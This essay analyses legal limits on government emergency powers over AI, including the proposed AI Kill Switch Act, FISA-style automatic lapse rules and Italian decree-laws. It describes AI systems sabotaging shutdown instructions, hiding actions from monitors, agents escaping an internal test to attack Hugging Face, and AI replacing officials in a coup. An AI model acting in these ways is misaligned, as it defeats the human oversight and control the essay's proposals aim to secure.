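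### Does law or politics do the restraining?

In *The Executive Unbound*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law constrains modern presidents only weakly, because legislatures hand over broad powers and judges defer in a crisis. They think elections and public opinion constrain presidents more. A president needs people to believe that he is acting in good faith, and he may accept limits on his power in order to convince them.

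The June shutdown of Anthropic's models partly supports this view, since the government had economic and political reasons to settle and no court forced it to. But voters can punish only what they know about, so an official who secretly copies a model's weights has little to fear from public opinion. One who freezes the accounts of an unpopular group might even gain votes. Courts are most valuable in such cases, if somebody finds out in time to sue.

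William Scheuerman, a political theorist, puts more weight on speed. He argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* that legislatures are built to deliberate while executives can act at once, so power gradually shifts to executives as social and economic life gets faster. If he is right, AI will probably widen the gap between an order and its review.

Yet an executive has usually been able to act only as fast as the people who carry out its orders. In South Korea, reluctant soldiers gave lawmakers time to vote. Scheuerman's argument becomes much stronger if the executive no longer needs people to enforce its orders.

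### The AIG takeover: no damages after ten years

If the prospect of paying compensation restrains governments, the effect should be clearest when claims are very large. One such claim arose from the financial crisis. On 16 September 2008 the US government approved an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to save the insurer American International Group (AIG) from bankruptcy. In return it demanded 79.9% of the company, and AIG's board agreed.

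Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the United States in November 2011, according to Quimbee's study guide *Starr International Co. v. United States*. It sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States, held that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the Federal Reserve to take its stake in AIG.

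The judge nevertheless awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so they had suffered no economic loss. The Harvard Law Review case comment *Starr International Co. v. United States* discusses this part of the ruling.

Starr then lost the finding of illegality too. An appeals court vacated it on 9 May 2017 without deciding whether the takeover had been lawful, because it held that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders, according to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 March 2018, nine and a half years after the loan.

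An AI laboratory could face both obstacles. Officials who take over a laboratory that is short of money can argue that it would have failed anyway. If the laboratory's board accepts the takeover under pressure, its investors may have no claim of their own.

Some people thought the outcome was good for public safety. Stempel (2017) reported for Reuters that Dennis Kelleher of the non-profit Better Markets hoped regulators could now respond to financial shocks "without worrying about courts second-guessing them years later". Kelleher saw the deterrent effect of late review as a drawback. The bailout grew to $182.3 billion, AIG repaid it, and taxpayers made nearly $23 billion. If fear of a lawsuit had delayed the loan by a week, the government might have lost the chance to prevent a collapse. An official who has to shut down a dangerous model overnight could hesitate for the same reason.

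### The tariff refunds: most of the money came back

Importers did far better after President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). By then the government had collected about $166 billion from some 330,000 importers.

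The justices did not say whether or how the government should return the money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that the refund process was likely to be a "mess". In March the US Court of International Trade began ordering customs officials to recalculate the duties. The refund portal opened on 20 April, and the first payments reached importers in early May, according to Business Standard's *Tariff refunds of $35.5 billion cleared for importers after US SC ruling*.

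By early October the government had repaid about $126 billion, including interest, according to *Relief In Sight*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq. That is roughly three quarters of what it had collected. The rest is harder to recover. The government argues that the Supreme Court's decision in *CASA* bars the trade court from ordering refunds for importers who never sued. On 8 October the trade court certified a class action for importers that the portal does not cover, and estimated that roughly $30 billion might otherwise stay in the Treasury.

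Lawyers for the class have since asked for an order making those refunds automatic. The government has until 9 December to respond (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*). On 2 December customs officials were still extending the portal to more kinds of import.

It helped the importers that they had lost money and that customs had a record of about 53 million shipments, which made the loss easy to calculate. They also did not have to show what would have happened without the tariffs, the point on which Starr's claim for damages failed. A company could claim for lost computing time in the same way, but the loss from a copied model would be much harder to calculate.

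Even accurate refunds can go to the wrong people. Consumers bore much of the cost of the tariffs through higher prices, but importers receive the refunds. ProPublica's *We're Publishing the Tariff Refunds the Government Has Refused to Disclose* identified at least nine companies spending their refunds on bonuses. If a court compensated an AI developer for an unlawful shutdown, the businesses that relied on its model might similarly get nothing.

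The prospect of refunds also did not stop the administration from trying again. Trump told Fox News that the ruling still let him impose tariffs "in a different manner". After the ruling, the administration imposed a 10% worldwide tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. On 7 May the trade court found that tariff unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended the judgment. When the tariff expired in July, the administration imposed new ones on 60 economies under section 301 of the same act, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*.

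Losing in court did limit him, because section 122 allows a tariff for only 150 days and he then had to find another legal basis. Political pressure has not ended the tariffs either, although Rogelberg links them to the anger over living costs that hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. On Posner and Vermeule's view, voters should have restrained him more than the courts, but only the courts have made the government refund money, and it is still resisting some of the refunds.

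The two cases give little reason to expect that the possibility of a compensation claim much later will stop a determined president. The prospect of review probably has more effect on the staff who would carry out the order and might be held responsible for it.

### Removing the people who hesitate

AI enforcement could take soldiers and civil servants out of the process. O'Keefe (2026) explains in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that they have strong reasons to resist abuses because they have their own values, have an independent duty to obey the law, and lack many of the legal protections a president enjoys. An AI system would not fear prosecution or worry about its reputation after leaving government. Unless required to do otherwise, developers could build it to obey every instruction.

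Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. It argues that even dictators need soldiers and officials, which spreads some power through society, but that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to one person. In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the president replaces staff with loyal systems.

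The Forethought report, published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that time, including at military strategy and cyberattack. Freezing accounts or canceling permits takes much less capable AI, so an agency could lose the resistance from its own staff long before anyone could use AI to stage a coup.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much automation could weaken that resistance. Suppose ten employees must each act before an abusive order takes effect, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If software that never refuses takes over eight of the ten jobs, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

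The real effect could be smaller, because a manager can often give a refused task to someone else. Staff also refuse some justified orders. If each of the ten refused 1% of those, together they would hold up about 10%, while the two remaining employees would hold up about 2%. An agency that automates the work would therefore act faster in a real emergency as well as in an abusive one.

It is hard to say how many federal AI systems have replaced a person who could have refused an order. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI as of 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, but those totals do not show how many replaced such a person.

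### The student records of 2025

A small team with a database can already act against thousands of people. In mid-March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began comparing the records of about 1.3 million international students with a national crime database. The search produced about 16,000 matches, which staff narrowed to about 6,400, according to the American Institute of Physics. Many of the 6,400 had been arrested but never convicted.

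The department sent the list to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas. Homeland Security also terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that tracks international students' legal status. On 10 April the government told Congress that it had terminated more than 4,700.

AI does not appear to have been involved. According to Bloomberg Tax, a senior official, Andre Watson, testified that 10 to 20 employees ran the names through the database. Ordinary matching software can do that, though the reported testimony does not rule out AI at some other step.

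Students filed nearly a hundred federal lawsuits, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), and judges in at least five states granted restraining orders. On 25 April a government lawyer announced that Immigration and Customs Enforcement would restore the records, at least until it had written a policy on terminations. This was 15 days after the report to Congress and about six weeks after the matching began. One student's lawyer said the government had told him the change would also cover students who had not sued, according to KQED's *ICE Is Reversing Termination of Legal Status for International Students Around US*.

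The lawsuits worked well as a late remedy, partly because the government could easily reactivate a record. But they didn't restore everything the students had lost, and some students had already left the country. NAFSA, an association for international education, pointed out that the announcement also didn't cover revoked visas. Courts have generally treated visa revocations as beyond their review, so the students had less leverage over those.

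The prospect of lawsuits did not deter the terminations. If anyone on the team objected, that did not stop them either. A team of 20 has fewer people who might refuse than an agency where hundreds of caseworkers each decide a few files, and an AI system that also chose the targets and sent the notices could make the team even smaller.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could try to build some of the lost resistance into the software. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and co-authors propose that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others and assumes that they must still obey the law. For example, if a statute required evidence against each account holder before a freeze, a law-following system would refuse an instruction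 to freeze the accounts of everyone who had donated to an opposition party.

Such a system could be a stronger check than a reluctant clerk. Every copy would refuse at any hour, so a manager could not get around one refusal by asking another copy. But if the system misread the law, every copy would make the same mistake, whereas ten clerks might not all make it.

Legality can also be hard to judge, as the courts' split over Anthropic showed, and an AI system would have to decide within seconds. If it refused every doubtful order, it would block many justified ones. It might do better to refuse only clearly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a named official, who would have to sign them and could later answer for them in court.

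Some abuses are not illegal. O'Keefe concedes that the law will always have gaps, and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators wrote existing laws for people, so those laws may allow acts that are harmless when one person does them but very damaging when AI systems repeat them at enormous speed and scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to software.

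Someone also has to verify that the system puts the law first. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that the only agencies able to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. A president who wanted an obedient system could tell those agencies to approve it. Forethought therefore recommends audits of the models, testing by several independent groups, and military AI from more than one supplier, though it accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

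### Consent before deployment

O'Keefe's more recent proposal would have Congress decide before an agency starts using an AI system. Congress would list areas especially open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations, and ban AI there by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would submit a plan describing the model, its safeguards, who may operate it and what changes they may make. Congress would then have to approve the plan by ordinary law.

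A slow legislature does less damage under this plan because it debates before anyone can issue an order through the system. The plan also puts the risk on individuals, since federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. That should worry a contractor's engineer more than a refund paid by the Treasury would worry a president.

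Responsible Statecraft describes a narrower bill that would require the defence secretary to ask Congress for a joint resolution of approval before using fully autonomous weapons.

The main objection to O'Keefe's plan is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. He proposes a new congressional office with its own technical staff, divided between the majority and the minority, but admits that more resources are unlikely to be enough. If Congress failed to approve a useful system before a crisis, the agency would face the crisis without it. O'Keefe would reduce that risk by letting agencies develop and test systems without asking Congress first, so that Congress would need only to pass the approval, though that could still take weeks.

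The approval would also have to define permitted changes precisely. If Congress approved a system to detect payment fraud, an official could rewrite its criteria to target political donors. The plan would treat that as a new use requiring new consent, but someone outside the agency would have to notice the change.

O'Keefe would exempt narrow AI systems, which he thinks are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be dangerous. That would spare Congress from voting on every piece of routine software. The exemption would probably also cover a program that only matched names, even if officials used its results to terminate 4,700 student records.

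## Could the law fix limits before the emergency?

O'Keefe's plan would have Congress decide in advance which AI systems an agency may use. Congress could also set limits in advance on what officials may order in an emergency. Such a limit applies as soon as an official gives an order. For example, if a statute forbids officials from ordering the deletion of a model's last copy and one of them phones a developer to demand this, the developer's lawyer can cite the statute and refuse within minutes. The model will then still exist if a court has to settle the dispute weeks later.

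### What such a law would contain

The trigger is the event that lets officials use the emergency power, such as an AI system copying itself onto machines that its operator does not control. A legislature can require that the event has already happened, or it can let officials act on a danger they expect. The first rule would be harder to abuse, but officials might have to wait until people got hurt.

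An evidence rule sets out what officials must know and write down before they act. It might require a signed finding that names the system and describes the incident, with the relevant logs attached. Officials might need an hour to prepare it, and a judge could examine it the next morning. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter of June 2026.

The law would also list the permitted measures in order of severity. Officials might slow a model down, switch off one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. An official who chose a severe measure would have to explain why a milder one would not work.

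The law could forbid some acts altogether, such as copying a model's weights for the government's own use or letting an AI system freeze accounts without a person's signature. These bans matter most for single acts that no later check can undo. But an absolute ban can do harm. If thieves are about to steal the weights of a dangerous model, deleting every copy may be the safest choice, so a legislature might allow deletion with a judge's consent instead of banning it.

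The law could require a second official to agree before an emergency order takes effect. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed a similar check for nuclear weapons, which the US president can order the military to use without anyone else's consent. Unless the president was responding to a nuclear attack, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was lawful.

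Getting a second signature takes much less time than a court hearing. With τ = 3 days in the earlier formula, waiting an hour loses about 1.4% of a justified order's benefit, while a two-day freeze loses 49%. If the danger grows so fast that τ is 3 hours, an hour's wait loses 28%. A law could therefore let an official act alone while a system is spreading and get the second signature afterwards. The main weakness is that a president can usually dismiss cabinet members who refuse to sign, so an official with a fixed term would be a stronger check.

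Finally, the law would set a maximum duration for each order and require people to preserve whatever is needed to reverse it. For a shutdown, that means the weights, the logs and a list of affected customers. For a freeze on bank accounts, that means a record of each frozen account and the reason for freezing it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law contains all these parts, but a pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), has some of them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their models, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it.

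The table compares the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with the parts described above.

| Part | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Evidence | The secretary's own determination, with no standard of proof |
| Permitted measures | Action "proportionate" to the incident, which may include ending users' access or shutting the model down |
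| Forbidden acts | None |
| Second official | The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their consent |
| Maximum duration | None |
| Preservation | The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records |

The copy Lieu published is stamped 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. According to Perez, the introduced version grants the same power to issue orders, sets the same appeal deadlines and also has no time limit.

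The bill defines four kinds of covered incident. In the first, an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system. In the third, it behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The fourth, a "loss-of-control scenario", occurs when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

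Officials could check fairly easily whether ten people had died. The loss-of-control test is much looser. One of its examples is a system that behaves contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", which might cover a hospital's scheduling assistant that ignores an instruction once. The response has to be proportionate, so the secretary could not lawfully shut down a whole model over that. But the secretary would make that judgment first, and a court might not review it for weeks.

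The secretary would also have to update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. This would help the law keep up with the technology. It would also give the official who holds the emergency power some control over who is subject to it.

The duty to preserve the weights is probably the bill's best protection against irreversible harm. Perez finds that no other American proposal for stopping AI systems includes it. Although the list of permitted measures is open-ended, this duty makes an order to delete a model very hard to defend. But the duty falls on the company, and nothing in the bill forbids officials to copy the weights. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to a developer's servers. It could still subpoena "documents", and a government lawyer might argue that the weights are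 documents.

The bill covers only one of the three kinds of emergency action. It sets no limits on taking over a data centre or on using AI to enforce orders.

### How the appeal would work

Suppose the department orders a company to shut down a model at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays offline in the meantime. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the secretary has until noon on the following Monday to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the petition is denied, so the secretary can reject it without explaining why.

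The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill does not appear to require the company to wait for the secretary's answer, so it could file on the first day. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the same court took 28 days to deny Anthropic's emergency motion in the spring of 2026.

With τ = 3 days, an answer on day 7 could prevent about 10% of the harm from an abusive order, and a court ruling on day 28 almost none. The preservation duty should make most shutdowns easier to reverse than a τ of 3 days implies. If τ is 30 days, the answer could prevent 79% of the harm and the ruling 39%. The secretary is unlikely to admit a mistake within a week, though, so 39% is probably more realistic.

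Most companies would obey an order before contesting it. The department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that waited seven days for the secretary's answer before obeying would risk up to $140 million in fines.

If the company loses, the order would last until the secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to vote.

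These rules help when a shutdown is justified. A company could not bring a dangerous model back online just by filing a petition, and no deadline would force the department to release the model before engineers had fixed the problem. A legislature could keep most of that benefit and still make orders expire after 14 days unless the secretary renewed them with new evidence.

### Would the bill have applied in 2026?

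The bill would probably not have applied to Claude Fable 5 in June. The bill's triggers concern what an AI system does against its developer's wishes, but the Commerce Department feared that people would get past the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. The department could still have sent its export-control letter, because the bill leaves the government's other powers in place.

It is also doubtful whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The secretary could argue that the test ended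 when the agents broke into another company's systems, but would find it harder to get around the requirement that a company offer the technology to outsiders.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, because otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that in September the Senate blocked a simpler bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to build systems that people can shut down.

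The new Congress may be more willing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 senators, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators.

### Other proposals

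The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let officials act earlier. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* gives the example of a risk involving 50 or more deaths or serious injuries.

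If tests showed that a model could soon help someone release a deadly virus, the commerce secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act before anyone died, whereas the homeland security secretary would have no covered incident to rely on. But a forecast of 50 deaths is easier to exaggerate than a count of ten, so a trigger based on future harm needs a stricter evidence rule. Trahan is revising the bill. She published a summary of her version on 19 November but had not released the text a week later.

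Anthropic has lobbied for a draft bill that would require a judge's consent before the government could halt a model's release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the power would cover risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An independent evaluator would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

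The judge would see the evidence before the government acted, which none of the checks in the June case would have guaranteed. But the procedure would delay action. If the evaluator used all 72 hours, a shutdown with τ = 3 days would lose about 63% of its benefit before the judge had read anything. Anthropic would also benefit from a high threshold and a slow procedure.

The draft fills an important gap in the Kill Switch Act by barring any other department or official from ordering a laboratory to stop releasing a model. Without such a clause, an official who could not meet the new law's trigger could use an older law instead. The Pentagon was able to keep Anthropic excluded in 2026 partly because it had relied on two statutes and lost on only one.

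In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The outline has no operative wording, so lawyers can't yet test its triggers or deadlines as they can those of the Kill Switch Act. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would let a new federal department order dangerous AI systems disconnected, modified or, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* puts it, "rendered inoperative". Rendering a system inoperative could be permanent if nobody had to preserve a copy.

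California lawmakers have tried twice to write shutdown duties into law. In 2024 the legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training run and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill.

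The PAUSE Act, which did not become law either, dealt with a much smaller emergency. If a user of a companion chatbot credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The bill could set a precise trigger, a single measure and a condition for restarting because it dealt with one kind of event that happens often. Legislators know much less about what a runaway AI system would do.

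### Perez's survey

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contained a binding requirement, and only three of those provided a way to stop a system already running.

One of the three, the European Union's AI Act, requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law does not settle which agency should act. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities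 can require a suspension.

None of the forty says who may let a stopped system return to service, or on what evidence.

Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases a stop had been possible but something was missing, and in 506 of those the law gave no one the authority to require a stop. That figure depends partly on his decision to class harms from deepfakes as gaps in the law. But for AI agents, which act with limited supervision, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Emergency powers over agents would therefore achieve little unless the law also required companies to build ways to stop them, as the Kill Switch Act would.

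Stopping an agent may also require several companies to act. Suppose an agent runs on one firm's server, uses a second firm's model and pays through a third. If the second firm switches off the model, payments the agent has already ordered may still go through. Perez would let the supervising agency give orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure firms as well as to developers. All the firms involved would have to agree on a plan before anyone deployed the system.

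The agency could use this power only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The people affected could get a prompt review.

His main concern about evidence is that developers know their models best and have the most to lose from a shutdown. He would give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. He would also let businesses that use a model force an official decision within a fixed time by reporting credible signs of danger. In June, officials had Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply. An evaluator who already had access to Fable 5 might have repeated Amazon's test over the weekend.

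Perez would also require every order to state testable conditions for restarting a system and name who can certify that the company has met them. A company could spend months failing to prove that its model was "safe", but it could show within days that a new filter blocked a particular technique in 99% of trials.

### Do crises fit a list?

But the next crisis may not look like anything legislators imagined. Lieu's copy of the Kill Switch Act, for example, is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the text already fits that attack badly.

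Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, answers a similar objection about financial emergencies. Menon, a law student at the University of Virginia, wants Congress to define in advance what triggers emergency powers, what they cover and how long they last. The Federal Reserve can lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, a phrase Congress never defined. Banking regulators can exceed their normal limits to prevent "serious adverse effects" on the financial system. They used this power to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including amounts above the usual $250,000 limit, although Silicon Valley Bank was the 16th largest US bank and Signature was smaller.

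Menon thinks vague powers can also make officials too cautious. An official who fears that a court will later call a rescue unlawful may wait until the bank has collapsed, but could act at once if a statutory trigger had clearly been met. If Menon is right, pre-authorized limits would reduce both abusive actions and justified actions that come too late.

He offers two existing laws as models, but they support him less than he suggests. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, lists hurricanes, earthquakes, snowstorms and other natural catastrophes. It also lets the president declare an "emergency" whenever federal help is needed to lessen the threat of a catastrophe. This trigger is broad. The Defense Production Act requires specific findings before the president can control a material in the civilian market. But lawyers disagree about what officials can demand from AI companies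 under it, so a clear trigger is not enough if the permitted measures are vague.

Menon concedes that regulators would lose the freedom to act when no trigger applied, but he thinks legal certainty is worth that loss. The loss may be greater for AI, because Congress could draw on long experience of storms and bank runs but has seen only a few serious AI incidents.

Another of Menon's arguments applies better here. Critics of detailed statutes say legislators should leave technical matters to expert agencies. He replies that the White House increasingly directs those agencies anyway, and that Congress can hire its own experts, as it did in the 1970s when it created the Office of Technology Assessment.

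In a 2009 essay on the war on terror, the political theorist Stephen Holmes gave a more general reason to write rules for emergencies. He argued that hospital emergency staff follow protocols because people under pressure make avoidable mistakes. Officials who had to shut down an AI model urgently could likewise use a short checklist: save the weights, warn the hospitals that depend on the model, and record who gave the order. But medical protocols are based on thousands of similar cases, and nobody has that much experience with AI emergencies. The comparison therefore supports fixed steps for carrying out an order more than a fixed list of reasons for giving one.

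A legislature could list specific events for which officials may use the full range of measures. For any other serious and imminent danger, officials could take only reversible steps, for perhaps three days, and only with a second official's consent. They could still respond to a surprise, but not use it as an excuse to delete a model or copy its weights.

### Can officials stretch the limits or ignore them?

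Officials can also claim that an event fits a trigger when it does not. President Trump, for example, declared trade deficits a national emergency to justify tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down.

Numerical thresholds are harder to abuse than phrases such as "loss of control", but an official could still blame an AI system for $100 million in losses from an ordinary software failure and classify the evidence. Bans on specific acts are more reliable because they don't depend on how serious the emergency is. If a statute bans copying the weights in every case, exaggerating the danger would not make copying them legal.

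A president may ignore the limits, as officials did when deportation flights continued to El Salvador despite Judge Boasberg's order. No wording can prevent that, but a clear prohibition makes it easier for other people to refuse. In South Korea, the head of the special forces had to judge for himself that the order to remove lawmakers was illegal. An engineer told by officials to copy a model should not have to interpret the phrase "proportionate action" in an emergency. She could recognise a breach of a one-sentence ban immediately, and so could an AI system built to follow the law.

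Limits on orders also don't cover requests, such as the one that led OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. A statute could require officials to put such requests in writing and send Congress a copy within a day. Companies might still agree to them, but Congress would know what the government had asked for.

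## Could an emergency order undo itself?

A statute can forbid certain emergency orders outright, and it could attach two automatic consequences to those it allows. Under an automatic lapse, an order loses its force unless another body, such as a court, confirms it by a deadline. Under an automatic reversal, officials must restore what the order changed once it has lapsed.

Suppose the government takes control of 2,000 chips in a data centre on 1 March, under an order that lapses after seven days unless a judge approves it. If no judge does, officials' right to use the chips ends on 8 March. A reversal rule would also require them to return control to the owner, reconnect the customers they cut off and delete any files they copied.

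If a legal power lapses but nothing reverses the actions taken under it, very little may change. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the agencies would probably continue the surveillance through March 2027 anyway, under certifications they already had.

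### Emergency surveillance in the United States

Another part of the same act comes closer to automatic reversal. The government normally needs a special court's order to use electronic surveillance inside the United States against a suspected foreign agent. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise it first. The attorney general must reasonably conclude that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one, tell a judge when authorising the surveillance, and apply for the order within seven days.

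If the judge refuses, or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance must stop. Under govinfo's *Issuance of order*, the government then cannot use what it collected as evidence or disclose it in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal employees also cannot use information about "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) in any other way without those persons' consent.

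Congress could not make officials forget what they had heard, so it restricted how they could use the information. But the attorney general can approve the use of information about Americans if it indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Outside official proceedings, the restrictions do not protect foreigners. The attorney general, who authorised the surveillance, also assesses whether officials have complied.

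The act has a stricter rule for when a foreigner whom an agency was lawfully watching abroad is found in the United States. The agency can continue watching for up to 72 hours if stopping would put someone's life or safety at risk. If it gets neither emergency authorisation nor a court order, it must not keep what it collected during those hours, subject to the same exception for threats to life.

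It is hard to judge how well these rules work, because the court sits in secret and hears only the government. In its first decades it refused very few applications of any kind. That could mean officials prepared their cases carefully, or that judges who heard one side seldom found a reason to refuse. In 2024 Congress ordered new procedures to ensure applications targeting Americans are accurate and complete, which suggests Congress did not fully trust the applications.

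The deadline is also six days longer than it used to be. The original 1978 text, reproduced by GUARDINT, gave the attorney general only 24 hours to apply. When harm becomes permanent within days, the extra time can make a ruling nearly useless.

The duty to tell a judge immediately may be the most useful part for AI. If a secret order called for copying a company's model weights, a judge who was told at the start and had to rule within a week could review the order without waiting for the company to find out and sue.

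Congress also shielded companies from lawsuits when they help with emergency surveillance. A similar protection would make cloud companies quicker to obey a justified AI order, but it would remove one of their reasons to question an abusive one.

### Italian decree-laws

Italy has a more radical rule for legislation. In cases of extraordinary necessity and urgency, the government can issue a decree-law, which immediately has the force of ordinary law. The government must present it to both houses of Parliament the same day. If Parliament does not convert the decree into law within 60 days, it loses its effects *ex tunc*, as if it had never been adopted (Anro, 2020).

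Suppose a decree of 1 March fines a cloud company for refusing an order, and Parliament has not converted the decree into law by 30 April. The fine loses its legal basis, so the company can ask for its money back. Under the US National Emergencies Act, by contrast, the company would still owe the fine.

Cancelling a decree from the beginning can also harm people who relied on it. If the cloud company obeyed the decree and cut off a customer, the customer might sue it for breach of contract. The Italian constitution therefore lets Parliament pass a law to settle legal relations that arose under an unconverted decree, according to the English version on the blog FromRome.info. Parliament could use such a law to protect the cloud company or to preserve some effects of a decree it never approved.

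The deadline did not restrain Italian governments much at first. When a decree was about to expire, they often reissued it with much the same content, so a measure could last for years without Parliament's approval. In 1996 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not reissue a decree that Parliament had not converted into law unless it had new grounds of necessity and urgency or changed the content substantially. Long chains of reissued decrees largely ended after that.

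Even without reissued decrees, treating a decree as if it never existed would not bring back a model that engineers deleted on day 2.

Italy has a much shorter deadline for police measures that restrict someone's liberty. In exceptional and urgent cases, the police can act before getting judicial approval, but they must report the measure to the judicial authorities within 48 hours. If the authorities do not ratify it within the next 48 hours, the measure counts as revoked and has no effect, according to UNHCR's *Constitution of Italy*. Someone detained without that approval should therefore be free within four days.

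### Who should bear the cost of silence?

In both countries, the government loses its power if the reviewer does nothing. A legislature can also write the rule so that the reviewer's inaction hurts a company or the public instead.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model, or one they have substantially modified, before releasing it. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

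A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. But if the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway, MeriTalk reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company's petition against a shutdown fails if the secretary does not answer.

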